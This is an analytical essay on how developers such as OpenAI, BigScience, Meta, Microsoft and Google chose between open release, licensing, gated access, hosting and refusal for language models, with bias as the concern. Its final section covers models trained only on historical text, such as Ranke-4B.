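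OpenGPT-2's developers had to guess at much of the training text. Like OpenAI, they started from links that Reddit users had approved. They kept only English pages, removed near-duplicates and dropped any page with fewer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had filtered its pages the same way, and their attempts to ask GPT-2's developers failed. OpenGPT-2 may therefore have different biases from GPT-2, even though it predicts text about as well.

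The copy had an advantage over the original for researchers studying where bias comes from, because Gokaslan and Cohen published their training text as well as their weights.

The two students who built the model gave two reasons for publishing it, neither related to bias. First, if they could build it, many others could too, so withholding it would stop few people. Second, large language models were the best available way to detect text written by such models.

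Their decision shows how fragile a voluntary delay is when any one of several groups can end it. If six groups have a working copy and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that all six hold back is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Other developers did follow OpenAI's example in 2019. Hugging Face declined to release a large GPT-2 model, Ai2 and the University of Washington released Grover in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already public.

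### The arguments at the time

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He set out a case for release because he thought nobody had yet made a good one. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign government trying to sway an election. Such a government could easily afford to train its own copy, which he expected to cost about $100,000, including trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore stop small organisations but not the most dangerous users.

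Howard argued that the only practical defence was to use the same tools to find disinformation and answer it, and that this would work better with many people taking part. Howard also thought people needed to try the model to understand what it could do, but saw a benefit in delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to let others prepare before publishing the details, and Howard didn't want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. Howard answered "Frankly, I don't know" to the question of whether OpenAI should release the model.

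Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued against releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient, replying to an article in the same magazine that had asked OpenAI to publish it. He worried most about faked public support. Fake comments backing the repeal of American net neutrality rules had been recognizable because nearly all of them had the same format. With GPT-2, a campaign could produce any number of short comments that all read differently. The model's lapses in consistency offered little protection, since a fake news story only has to roughly repeat its headline.

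Zelikman accepted much of Howard's argument, including that copies would probably appear within a few months and that governments and large companies could build their own. But Zelikman argued that lawmakers needed time and pressure to act, and that an open-ended refusal would press them harder than a fixed delay. Meanwhile, some non-profit institutions could use the model under contract for specific research. OpenAI's later schedule was closer to the fixed delay that Zelikman had thought less effective, and a few months is very little time to pass a law.

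Cohen went further than Howard, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. This was only partly true. OpenAI made its detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's text from web pages in GPT-2's training data. Outsiders could have tried the same thing with the samples OpenAI had published in May. But someone trying to evade a detector can train GPT-2 further on new text, which OpenAI found made detection less accurate. Outsiders couldn't study that with the full model until they had its weights. OpenAI partly conceded Cohen's point in November, when it said it was releasing the full model to help people detect GPT-2's output.

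Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. VentureBeat reported that some called the decision a publicity stunt and noted that OpenAI had since changed its non-profit status and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI gained a lot of attention by withholding the model, but this doesn't show its concerns were insincere.

Peter Eckersley called the staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details a group has to get right when it publishes risky research. He was director of research at the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the stages had achieved little for GPT-2 itself, since others could copy it so easily, but that they might set a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that AI researchers would need past cases to learn from when the stakes were higher, and that someone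 had to create them.

Staged release had mixed success as a precedent. Other developers copied it in 2019, but OpenAI chose hosted access for its next large model, GPT-3, because it could not adjust access to published weights if the model "turns out to have harmful applications". Years later, OpenAI's *Open model feedback* described a planned model as the company's first open language model since GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's reflections on the decision, which compare it to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

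### Did the delay prevent harm?

In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

This finding can't show that the delay worked, because OpenAI would expect to see little misuse whether the delay prevented it or the full model had never been dangerous. Suppose someone considers these two explanations equally likely, and OpenAI had a 90% chance of finding nothing under either one. After learning that OpenAI found nothing, that person should still consider them equally likely.

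The observation is also weak evidence about the full model. For the first six months the public had only smaller versions, so the people most likely to misuse the full model could not get it from OpenAI. From late August they could download OpenGPT-2, and by November others had released language models larger than GPT-2. There was no period for comparison in which the full model was public and people had not been warned about it. Skilled propagandists would also have tried to avoid notice, and OpenAI's detector would have missed some of their text.

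The search for misuse was even less informative about bias, because a search for spam and propaganda would miss stereotypes that users never asked for. People were already building products on the smaller models, including a code completion tool and a website where anyone could type a prompt. Cornell's readers rated whether text was believable, not how it portrayed women or Muslims.

Delay can reduce misuse even if the model doesn't change. It gives other people time to build detectors, websites time to tighten their rules, and readers time to learn suspicion, all of which still help after the release. But bias in the weights stays the same until someone retrains or corrects the model, and OpenAI reported no such correction between February and November. Its main addition for people worried about bias was the model card, which can help a careful developer but doesn't change the output.

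Delaying a release achieves little by itself. Suppose a model would produce 100,000 outputs a month, of which 1.2%, or 1,200, would be prejudiced. A nine-month delay would avoid at most 10,800 prejudiced outputs. It would avoid none if people used a smaller model instead, as they could with GPT-2, and that model had the same rate of prejudiced outputs. After the release, the delayed model would still produce 1,200 a month for as long as people used it.

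If the developer instead uses those nine months to halve the rate, the model produces 600 fewer prejudiced outputs every month after release. After a year and a half, the correction has prevented as many as the delay alone could have at best, and it continues to prevent more. A group that postpones a release because of bias should therefore decide at the start what it will try to correct, and test the model again before publishing it.

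## Choosing between open release, restricted access and refusal

A staged release determines when outsiders get a model, but a group also has to decide how much of it to release and on what terms. Solaiman places the options on a six-level scale, with examples from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or a paper | Imagen |
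| Staged | Successive versions over a period of months | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat window | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | A connection through which their own software can send prompts | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM |

More open release lets outsiders check more of the model but gives the developer less control over it. At several levels of access, the developer can also add conditions, such as approving users one at a time or making them accept a licence that forbids certain uses. These choices affect who uses the model, what they use it for, and who can study its faults, but they don't change the weights, so the model remains as biased as before.

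### Open weights with a warning: gaBERT

The simplest option is to publish the model and tell people what may be wrong with it. A team at Dublin City University did this with gaBERT, a masked language model for Irish. The team gathered 171 million words from six collections (Barry, Wagner and colleagues, 2021, *gaBERT*). Two of these, ParaCrawl and OSCAR, contain text crawled from the web and supplied 49% of the words between them.

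The team warned in the code and model cards that the scraped text "potentially contains ethically problematic content (bias, hate, adult content, etc.)" and that people should test any application thoroughly. Bias was therefore one of several reasons for the warning, but the team did not treat it as a reason to withhold the model.

The case for publishing gaBERT was strong. In a test with 100 Irish sentences, each missing a pronoun, it restored the original word 75 times, while multilingual BERT, the obvious alternative, did so 16 times. A model that fills gaps is also less likely than a chatbot to spread demeaning text. Without the published weights, nobody could have recreated gaBERT exactly from its code and data, because the training program offered no way to fix the random starting weights.

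The warning is of limited use because the team did not measure any particular bias, so users learn that they need to test the model but not what to look for. The team came close to measuring gender bias when it had the model fill in missing pronouns, the Irish for "him", "her" and "them", but it scored only whether each answer fitted the sentence. Anyone with the weights can write similar sentences about nurses and mechanics and compare the probabilities of "é" and "í". They would have to allow for grammatical gender, since both words can also mean "it".

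### A licence that forbids harmful uses: BLOOM

A group can publish the weights and try to control what people do with them. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, did this with BLOOM in July 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and generates text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, according to the model card reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023).

*BLOOM* (2022) presents the model's licence as a way to "strike a balance between unrestricted open-access and responsible-use". BigScience released the source code under an ordinary open-source licence and attached restrictions only to the weights. The restrictions also cover further training and distillation (training another model on BLOOM's output), so a company can't escape them by altering the model.

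BigScience's licence for BLOOM contains thirteen restrictions. Users may not exploit minors, offer medical advice, or publish BLOOM's text without saying that a machine wrote it. They also may not use BLOOM in ways that discriminate, intentionally or not, against people on legally protected grounds. A recruiter who ranked applicants with BLOOM in good faith would still break the licence if the ranking discriminated on those grounds.

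Bias was a minor reason for the licence. The paper refers to "potentially harmful use-cases" in general, and only a few of the thirteen restrictions deal with discrimination. BigScience says in its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it ruled out some uses because of the model's technical limitations and others because of ethical and legal concerns. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the choices also drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act.

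The licence hinders researchers very little. They can download BLOOM, repeat a published test and examine the model's internal workings. However, because of the licence's restrictions, BLOOM does not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

Enforcement is much harder. BigScience cannot see what happens to downloaded copies, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows which model an employer used. Someone who did discover a breach might have no right to sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on a later version of the licence, describes a hypothetical case in which a company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. It answers "I don't know" to whether the victim or BigScience can sue the harasser, and to whether BigScience can sue the company for failing to enforce the terms.

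There seems to be no public record of BigScience taking anyone to court over BLOOM. We can't infer much about compliance from this, because unnoticed breaches wouldn't lead to lawsuits either. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) maps the most downloaded models under each licence, but downloads measure a model's popularity rather than whether its users follow the rules.

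Some users objected to the rules themselves. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion BigScience opened, one user raised "a serious concern" about the clause on machine-written text, which applies in any context, from articles to chatbots. Others were unsure whether BLOOM was open at all and whether they could share modified versions, which they could. BigScience responded in August 2022 with the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a general licence that developers can apply to any AI model.

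### Weights for approved researchers: OPT-175B

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that imitates GPT-3, and restricted who could use it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) set out the terms. Anyone could have the eight smaller models, with up to 66 billion weights, along with the code and a logbook of the training. Researchers from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for the largest model, under a licence that excluded commercial use.

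Zhang and colleagues said they were limiting access to OPT-175B to focus effort on "quantifying the limitations of the LLMs first", before companies deployed such models widely. Bias was one of several reasons, since the limitations they listed include stereotypes and toxic language but also false statements, repetition and trouble following instructions. They also used bias as an argument for sharing the model, because large models were mostly available only through paid services, which in their view had held back work on bias and toxicity. Sharing would also save energy, since each outsider who had to train a copy would add to emissions. They estimated that training OPT-175B had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 for GPT-3.

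Unlike the gaBERT team, Meta measured the problem. The table compares OPT-175B with the hosted version of GPT-3.

| Test | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs: how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence (50% is neutral) | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| StereoSet: a similar stereotype score (50 is neutral) | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| Recognising racist or sexist statements without examples (1 is perfect) | 0.628 | 0.667 |
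| The same task with several examples and a "neither" option | 0.672 | 0.812 |

The two stereotype tests rank the models differently. The models' scores on CrowS-Pairs differ by 2.3 percentage points. Each score has a sampling error of about ±2.5 points, but the comparison is somewhat more precise because both models were tested on the same sentences. OPT-175B scored worse in seven of the nine categories, the same on disability and better on religion. Faulty items in the test make even this pattern uncertain.

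Zhang and colleagues had OPT-175B write 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, and found that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They suspect that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data are the cause. The same discussions could explain why OPT-175B was better at recognising hate speech, since a model has to be trained on abuse to identify it.

*OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* also notes an unresolved problem with its hate speech comparison. OpenAI may have added safety controls to the hosted GPT-3, in which case the paper compared a model without such controls to one that had them. Researchers whom Meta approved to use OPT-175B didn't have this problem, because Meta had deliberately left out any correction for bias or toxicity in order to match GPT-3.

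Restricting access to the largest model protected the public less than it might seem, because anyone could download the 66-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same text. The paper's bias tables cover only the largest model, so they don't show whether the smaller one was any less biased.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta used gated access again in February 2023 for LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers applied for access, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Solaiman had already warned that gated downloads were unreliable.

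After the leak, Meta's access restrictions no longer prevented deliberate misuse, because a propagandist doesn't care whether a model is stolen. They probably still limited some of the harm from bias, because much of that harm comes from ordinary products. A company that sells hiring software has good reason not to build it on leaked files whose licence forbids commercial use. But careful researchers whom Meta had not approved also had reason to avoid the files, so the leak was a poor substitute for open release.

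In July 2023 Meta stopped vetting requests case by case. People could download its next model, Llama 2, once they accepted a licence that allowed most commercial use but listed forbidden purposes. Meta's approach had been stricter than BigScience's, but it was now similar and had the same problem of enforcement.

### Leaving out one part: DialoGPT

A developer can publish the weights but leave out something people need in order to use them. Microsoft tried this in November 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges.

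The DialoGPT model was released without its decoder, a short program that picks a word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the reason in a footnote: "Owing to occasional toxic outputs, we are unable to release the generation code". The researchers had used a long list of banned phrases and removed many discussion groups likely to contain abuse, but the model still sometimes produced toxic text. People could see it generate text only by invitation, on a demonstration site.

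The stated reason was toxicity, and bias was at most a minor part of it. Zhang and colleagues warned that the output might reflect "gender and other historical biases" and that the model might agree with unethical statements. But they called the chance for others to investigate these faults a major motive for releasing the model.

The restriction lasted about two months, until Microsoft added a list of third-party decoders to its code page on 6 January 2020. Microsoft's project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), mentions a ten-line decoder from Hugging Face. Leaving out a part only works if the part is hard to replace, and any programmer who knew how language models work could write a decoder. Leaving it out may still have stopped a few casual users, and it let Microsoft avoid distributing a ready-made source of abuse.

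The published weights led to research on bias. *RedditBias* (2021) tested DialoGPT for prejudice about religion, race, gender and sexual orientation, then used four methods of reducing it to make 20 altered versions, which required changing the weights. The researchers also checked whether each version could still keep track of what a user wanted. The original scored 0.944 out of 1 on this skill. Sixteen versions stayed above 0.94, but two fell to about 0.69, so some of the methods badly damaged this skill.

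Other research questions require less access to a model. *Just Say No* (2021) examined how chatbots reply to 2,000 Reddit threads, many of them offensive. The researchers ran DialoGPT from its weights but used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft never restored the missing decoder to the project. The project's code page, last updated in 2022, still says the decoder is available only by invitation and recommends a successor called GODEL.

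### Hosted access only: GPT-3

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020, only as a hosted service. OpenAI (2020) gave three main reasons for this: selling access would pay for research, the models were so large that few organisations could run them, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by ending people's access.

Bias is not among OpenAI's three reasons, so it was a minor consideration at most. OpenAI admitted in answer to a separate question that its models "do exhibit biases that will be reflected in generated text". It promised to develop guidelines, do further research, and help customers find and reduce harmful bias.

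Hosting gave OpenAI a chance to prevent biased uses, because it reviewed every application before the customer could launch it. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how open-ended its output would be. A reviewer could in principle have rejected a program that ranked job applicants, or required a person to check its decisions, which is not possible with a downloadable model. But the questions OpenAI listed were mostly about misuse, and it did not publish how many applications it had refused because of bias.

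Outside researchers depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. In September 2020 its academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation, which is a sensible way to ration access if bias is the concern. Solaiman notes that outsiders used a testing program from EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind the service, which OpenAI had not told them.

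When Zhang and colleagues at Meta ran a reading test called MultiRC on the hosted GPT-3, they could not reproduce the scores in OpenAI's paper. They suspected a difference in testing methods but could not confirm it without the weights and the original test code. Outside researchers can no longer investigate the discrepancy on the hosted models because OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

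OpenAI has since defended its choice mainly with evidence about security. In a 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its hosted models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. The submission gives no example of a bias that hosting helped correct.

OpenAI's reasons for returning to open weights were also unrelated to bias. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. An executive at the software company Databricks told Fortune that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use its servers. OpenAI published such a model, gpt-oss, in August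 2025.

### Refusing to release a chatbot: Meena

In January 2020, three months after DialoGPT, Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that "tackling safety and bias in the models is a key focus area" and that, given the challenges, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo".

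Google cited both safety and bias in its refusal, which applied only to a public demonstration that would have let people chat with Meena on Google's servers. Adiwardana and Luong said that Google was still assessing the risks and benefits of releasing the weights and might publish them within months to help research. It doesn't appear to have done so.

The announcement contains no measurement of bias. Google had people rate whether Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena's average across the two scores was 79%, compared with 86% for humans. Adiwardana and Luong acknowledged that they had focused solely on these qualities. The full paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), describes a filter that removed potentially offensive messages from the training data, but a reader can't tell how much prejudice got through. Google may have had good grounds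 for concern, but it gave nobody outside the company a way to judge them.

Google published a set of Meena's conversations. Outsiders could read them and disagree with the ratings, but couldn't ask Meena about women or Muslims. Most couldn't build a similar model either, since Google had trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores.

The refusal also made comparisons one-sided. Microsoft had published DialoGPT's weights, so Google was able to test it in 300 conversations, where it scored 48% on the same scale. Microsoft had no way to test Meena. People could already get a chatbot trained on social media because DialoGPT was public, so withholding Meena only kept them from getting a better one.

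Two years later, Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) presented a successor, with safety objectives meant to prevent harm to users and to "avoid reinforcing unfair bias". In March 2023 Google moved from refusal to hosted access by opening Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. It had spent part of the delay working on the faults it had named.

### Refusing to release an image generator: Imagen

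Google's fullest explanation for refusing to release a model concerns Imagen, announced in May 2022. Imagen makes images, but it relies on T5, Google's language model trained on web pages, to turn the user's description into a series of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a second model gradually removes noise from a random starting image to produce a small picture. Two more models enlarge the picture.

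In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) kept T5's weights fixed while they trained the rest of Imagen. T5 therefore kept whatever associations it had learned from the web, and the researchers wrote that Imagen "inherits the social biases and limitations of large language models".

They gave several reasons for withholding the system:

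- People could use it for harassment and misinformation. Together with concerns about bias and exclusion, this led them to release neither the code nor a public demonstration.
- Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images with captions. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it.
- In Google's own small tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.
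- It was worse at drawing people. Raters preferred its image to a real photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when the pictures contained no people.

Bias was thus one of the reasons for withholding Imagen, and a much more prominent one than in the other cases. It appears in the arguments about social impact and data, and in the test results. Of the refusals described here, this one comes closest to being based on dataset bias.

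Imagen is still an imperfect precedent for withholding a text model. Google had already published T5, the biased language model Imagen used, so keeping Imagen private did not prevent anyone from getting it. Much of what worried Saharia and colleagues came from the images and captions, which a group withholding a text model doesn't have to consider. They also gave no figures for skin tone or gender bias, and left a thorough study of bias to future work.

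Only Google could do that study. Outsiders had just the paper and its sample images. The nine prompts in its opening figure describe subjects such as a corgi, a panda and a brain riding a rocket, but no people. Solaiman warns that samples without people reveal little about social bias. Saharia and colleagues recognised the drawbacks of secrecy and planned to look for a form of release that would balance outside audits against the risks of open access.

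The public soon had other image generators, including Stable Diffusion. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found striking stereotypes in widely available systems and called the combination of bias and easy access dangerous. These findings support Google's concern, but the researchers could document the stereotypes only because other developers had let people use their models. Google's refusal also did not stop biased images from spreading. Google later offered newer versions of Imagen as a hosted service.

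### What open-weight developers do now

Developers now commonly include some account of bias when they release a model, but these accounts vary a great deal. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss gives scores on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Google's card for its open-weight Gemma 3, from the same year, reports improvement on representational harm over earlier versions but gives no figures. It also says that the test prompts were all in English, so the results are of little use to someone who plans to use the model in another language, such as Polish.

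Ai2 went further by publishing its FairStress test, so others can run it on any model. Mozilla found in its survey of open releases that information about training data has not improved as much. Developers can now tell users how a model scored on a bias test, but they usually don't disclose enough about the training data for users to find out why.

Developers today refuse release mainly because of dangerous capabilities. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI described testing models for skill in cyberattacks, autonomous operation, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It said it would not deploy a model it rated high-risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium. The submission names no threshold for social bias. Under rules like these, a model could pass even if it gave every nursing job to a woman, and being unbiased would not offset a dangerous skill in cyberattacks.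 OpenAI also argued that developers of smaller, cheaper models should not have to run such tests, so most university groups that worry about web-scraped data would get no guidance from them.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the options for a group whose main concern is bias. Replication depends more on the code and data, which a group can publish under any option, than on the weights.

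| Option | Effect on harm from bias | Reproduction | Replication | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with a warning | Helps developers who read it and test for the fault | Anyone, given the test code | Easy if code and data are public | No |
| Use-restricted licence | Also deters organisations that fear a lawsuit | Anyone, given the test code | As above | No, though a breach may end the right to use the model |
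| Gated access | Keeps the model out of most products unless it leaks | Approved researchers only | Open to others if code and data are public | Only for people who do not yet have the files |
| One part left out | Very little if the part is easy to replace | Possible once someone rebuilds the part | Easy if the rest is public | Not for the parts already published |
| Hosted access only | Allows correction and review, if the developer looks for bias | Limited, and only while the same version is available | Hard without code and data | Yes |
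| Refusal | Prevents harm from this model, but people may use a worse one | None, beyond rechecking saved outputs | Possible from the paper, for those who can afford it | Yes, by releasing later |

Licences and access restrictions are better suited to limiting harm from bias than their poor record against misuse suggests. They work best on organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect, such as employers and banks, whose decisions can cause allocational harm by unfairly denying people jobs or loans. They do little about stereotypes in stories that people generate at home.

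Hosted access offers the most control, but it requires the developer to run a service, watch for bias and keep old versions available. A company can charge for this, but a university group often can't afford it and may realistically have to choose between publishing with conditions and not publishing at all.

Groups can also release some parts of a project and restrict others. Meta released the smaller OPT models to everyone and vetted people who wanted the largest, and Google withheld Meena but published its conversations. A small group worried about bias could release its code, test results and a sample of outputs immediately, and offer the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Other people could then check much of its work while it decided whether to publish the weights more widely.

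## Models trained on historical text: similar prejudice, different decisions

Between December 2025 and October 2026, four groups announced language models they had trained only on old books and newspapers. Racism, antisemitism and contempt for women were common in these texts, so a model that learns from them will repeat those prejudices. The groups made different decisions about release. A team in Zurich planned to limit access to researchers, two groups let anyone download their weights, and Szymon Kocur published weights, code and training text with terms of use.

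### Old print and the modern web

This training text comes from digitised print, not the modern web. Its authors wrote for editors and publishers. Libraries later scanned the pages, software converted the scans to text, and the developers downloaded the result. Kocur's Polish collection consists mostly of periodicals, and nearly four fifths of it comes from one library in Kraków. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an English model, TypewriterLM, with almost 98% of its text drawn from books in Harvard Library.

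Models trained on historical text are a useful comparison for web-trained models because a developer who publishes the weights of either kind loses control of them. But they are weak evidence of how much harm a web-trained model would do. An employer might use a modern chatbot to rank job applicants but is unlikely to use a model whose knowledge stops in 1913, so the historical model is unlikely to cause allocational harm. Readers will also notice its Edwardian style, whereas a stereotype in a modern reference letter looks like ordinary prose.

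Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that modern models learn from Victorian advertisements and medieval Persian poetry as well as Reddit posts. Some of the prejudice in a web-trained model may therefore come from historical text too.

### Why train a model only on old text?

Hindsight makes it harder for a historian to understand how people in 1938 saw the Munich Agreement. Modern language models have the same problem, because their training text covers what came next. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, because it is encoded in the model's weights. They instead propose training a new model only on text from before a chosen date, called the cutoff.

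Kocur's experiments support them, at least on spelling. Polish newspapers before 1918 often wrote "komisya" where modern Polish has "komisja". Kocur gave two modern Polish models a heading introducing an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of the day. They still used the modern form about 97% and 98% of the time. Given four real passages as examples, they used it 45% and 77% of the time, compared with 3% for Kocur's largest model. If a modern model can't consistently imitate the spelling of 1905, it may not consistently imitate the opinions of 1905 either. Training a modern model further on old text is another shortcut, but *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch kept to the divisions between periods better.

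Developers can test a cutoff by measuring how much a later word or event surprises the model:

Surprise = −(sum of log₂ *p*) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text. A byte is roughly one letter, so a score of 1 means the model gave each letter a probability of about one half, and a score of 4 means about one sixteenth. Kocur's largest model scored 0.89 on words from the period, such as the Polish for "telegraph", and 3.95 on later ones, such as "television". Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.39 on the period words and 1.26 on the later ones. Kocur had used some of the later words to filter the training text, which might have exaggerated the difference, but 14 other modern words, including "penicillin" and "radar", gave almost the same result.

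The same model cannot recognise a question about the future. Kocur asked it when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a building that had collapsed and killed a crown prince.

Some later text still gets past date cutoffs. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's errors to the way libraries catalogue journals. A journal founded before 1913 could carry its founding date on every volume, so a few much later volumes got through the filter, and the model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

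### Prejudice as an object of study

For historians, the opinions in these models are as valuable as their lack of knowledge about later events. On its project page, the Zurich team listed "racism, antisemitism, misogyny, imperialist views" among the views its models would reproduce, and called this "a crucial feature" because historians need to understand how such views became normal. Göttlich and colleagues hope to measure people's attitudes in times before opinion polls.

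The Zurich team trained versions of its model, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could ask each version whether married women should work and see where the answers change. If the developers had trained every version to treat men and women equally, the answers would probably be much the same, and the researcher would be measuring the developers' correction. Kocur similarly argues that suppressing antisemitism in the Polish models would reduce their value for the research they are meant to support.

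Modern text that leaks into a historical model's training data is a problem even when it makes the model less prejudiced. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values may have leaked into TypewriterLM along with modern facts, and that the values are harder to detect. A date after 1913 is clearly a leak, but a tolerant answer about homosexuality could come from a modern source or from an unusually liberal author of 1910.

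Developers are most likely to introduce modern values when they turn a model that continues text into a chatbot, because the sample answers used for this usually come from modern people or models. The Zurich team used GPT-5 for this step, though it tried to minimise interference with the "normative judgments acquired during pretraining". One reader of the team's sample answers found them tame for the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a sample answer only if its words came from a single pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of function words like "the" and "thou". But a modern model wrote the questions for their first thousand answers.

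Even an uncorrected model reflects only the people who got into print, in publications that a library kept and later scanned. Göttlich and colleagues cite another researcher's warning that such models may reproduce colonial hierarchies for this reason. The models also make up facts. Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events from before the models' cutoffs, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate detail. Talkie-1930 did best, with correct answers for 34.5% of events, while the best version of TypewriterLM was correct for 6.2%. A prejudiced answer is therefore worth checking against the original texts, but is weak evidence by itself of what people believed.

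The argument for leaving the prejudice in is strong, but it is only about what the model should contain. Historians could use the uncorrected model even if nobody else could.

### Four projects compared

The four projects differ in size and language as well as in access.

| | Ranke-4B | Talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM | Wieszcz-XIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
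| Training text | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 260 billion tokens of English, up to 1930 | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700 to 1913 | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, 1800 to 1918 |
| Weights | 4 billion | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 47, 107 and 349 million |
| Stated concern | Misuse and misrepresentation of the project | Values of the period | Offensive content, and risks to society as models improve | Period prejudice reaching the public unprompted |
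| Access | Planned for researchers | Weights open to anyone | Weights and data open to anyone | Weights, code and text open to anyone |
| Safeguards | "Responsible access framework", in development | A short warning | Warnings and guardrails promised for later releases | Content warning, terms of use and advice against unfiltered public chat |

Developers' caution did not increase with model size. Talkie-1930 has 37 times as many weights as Kocur's largest model but came with much less advice on using it. Nor did their caution correspond to a measured difference in prejudice. Kocur estimated how often the largest Polish model wrote something prejudiced, but Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM only for general ability and knowledge of later events. Nobody seems to have given all four models the same test for prejudice, so the claim that they are similarly prejudiced is an inference from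 their training texts.

### Ranke-4B: restricted access and the objections to it

On 18 December 2025, iamwil (2025) posted a link to the Zurich project on the forum Hacker News. The thread, *History LLMs*, drew more than 400 comments. Many people were enthusiastic about the team's invitation to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913", but then read that the team planned "a responsible access framework that makes models available to researchers for scholarly purposes". One disappointed reader concluded that the invitation "didn't mean me".

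The project page included sample answers on sensitive subjects, which readers had to click to reveal. One answered a question about homosexual men with a passage about "the homosexual man", as if describing a species. A reader wondered which decade's model would first accept homosexuality or female candidates. The samples show why the team was worried, but a few selected answers can't show how often the model would write such things.

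The most common objection to withholding the models was that the books are already in libraries. That argument is no stronger here than it is for prejudice on the public web. Other critics thought a warning would be enough, as it is when television channels show *The Birth of a Nation*, or that users could type an acknowledgement before starting. Some argued that the public had paid for the models and was entitled to them.

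A member of the Zurich team replied that the models had "dark corners" that someone could use to misrepresent the project's goals, and asked for ideas on how to prevent this. The developer later added that the team had never said it would lock the models away, and that it had announced a release to get criticism of its methods first, which is normal in its field. Some readers defended the team more firmly. One thought online communities could use such a model to spread discredited racial theories.

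The best objection to withholding the weights was that it would protect the team very little if the worry was a newspaper story about academics who had built a racist AI, since the published samples already contained enough material for one. The team's fear was understandable, but it was mainly about harm to the project rather than to the groups the model demeans, and a safeguard against one kind of harm may do nothing about the other.

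Prejudice in the training text seems to have been the main reason for the planned restriction on Ranke-4B. That makes it a closer precedent than GPT-2 or Meena for restricting a text model because of dataset bias. The precedent is limited because the text came from print and the team proposed gated access rather than refusing to publish the model.

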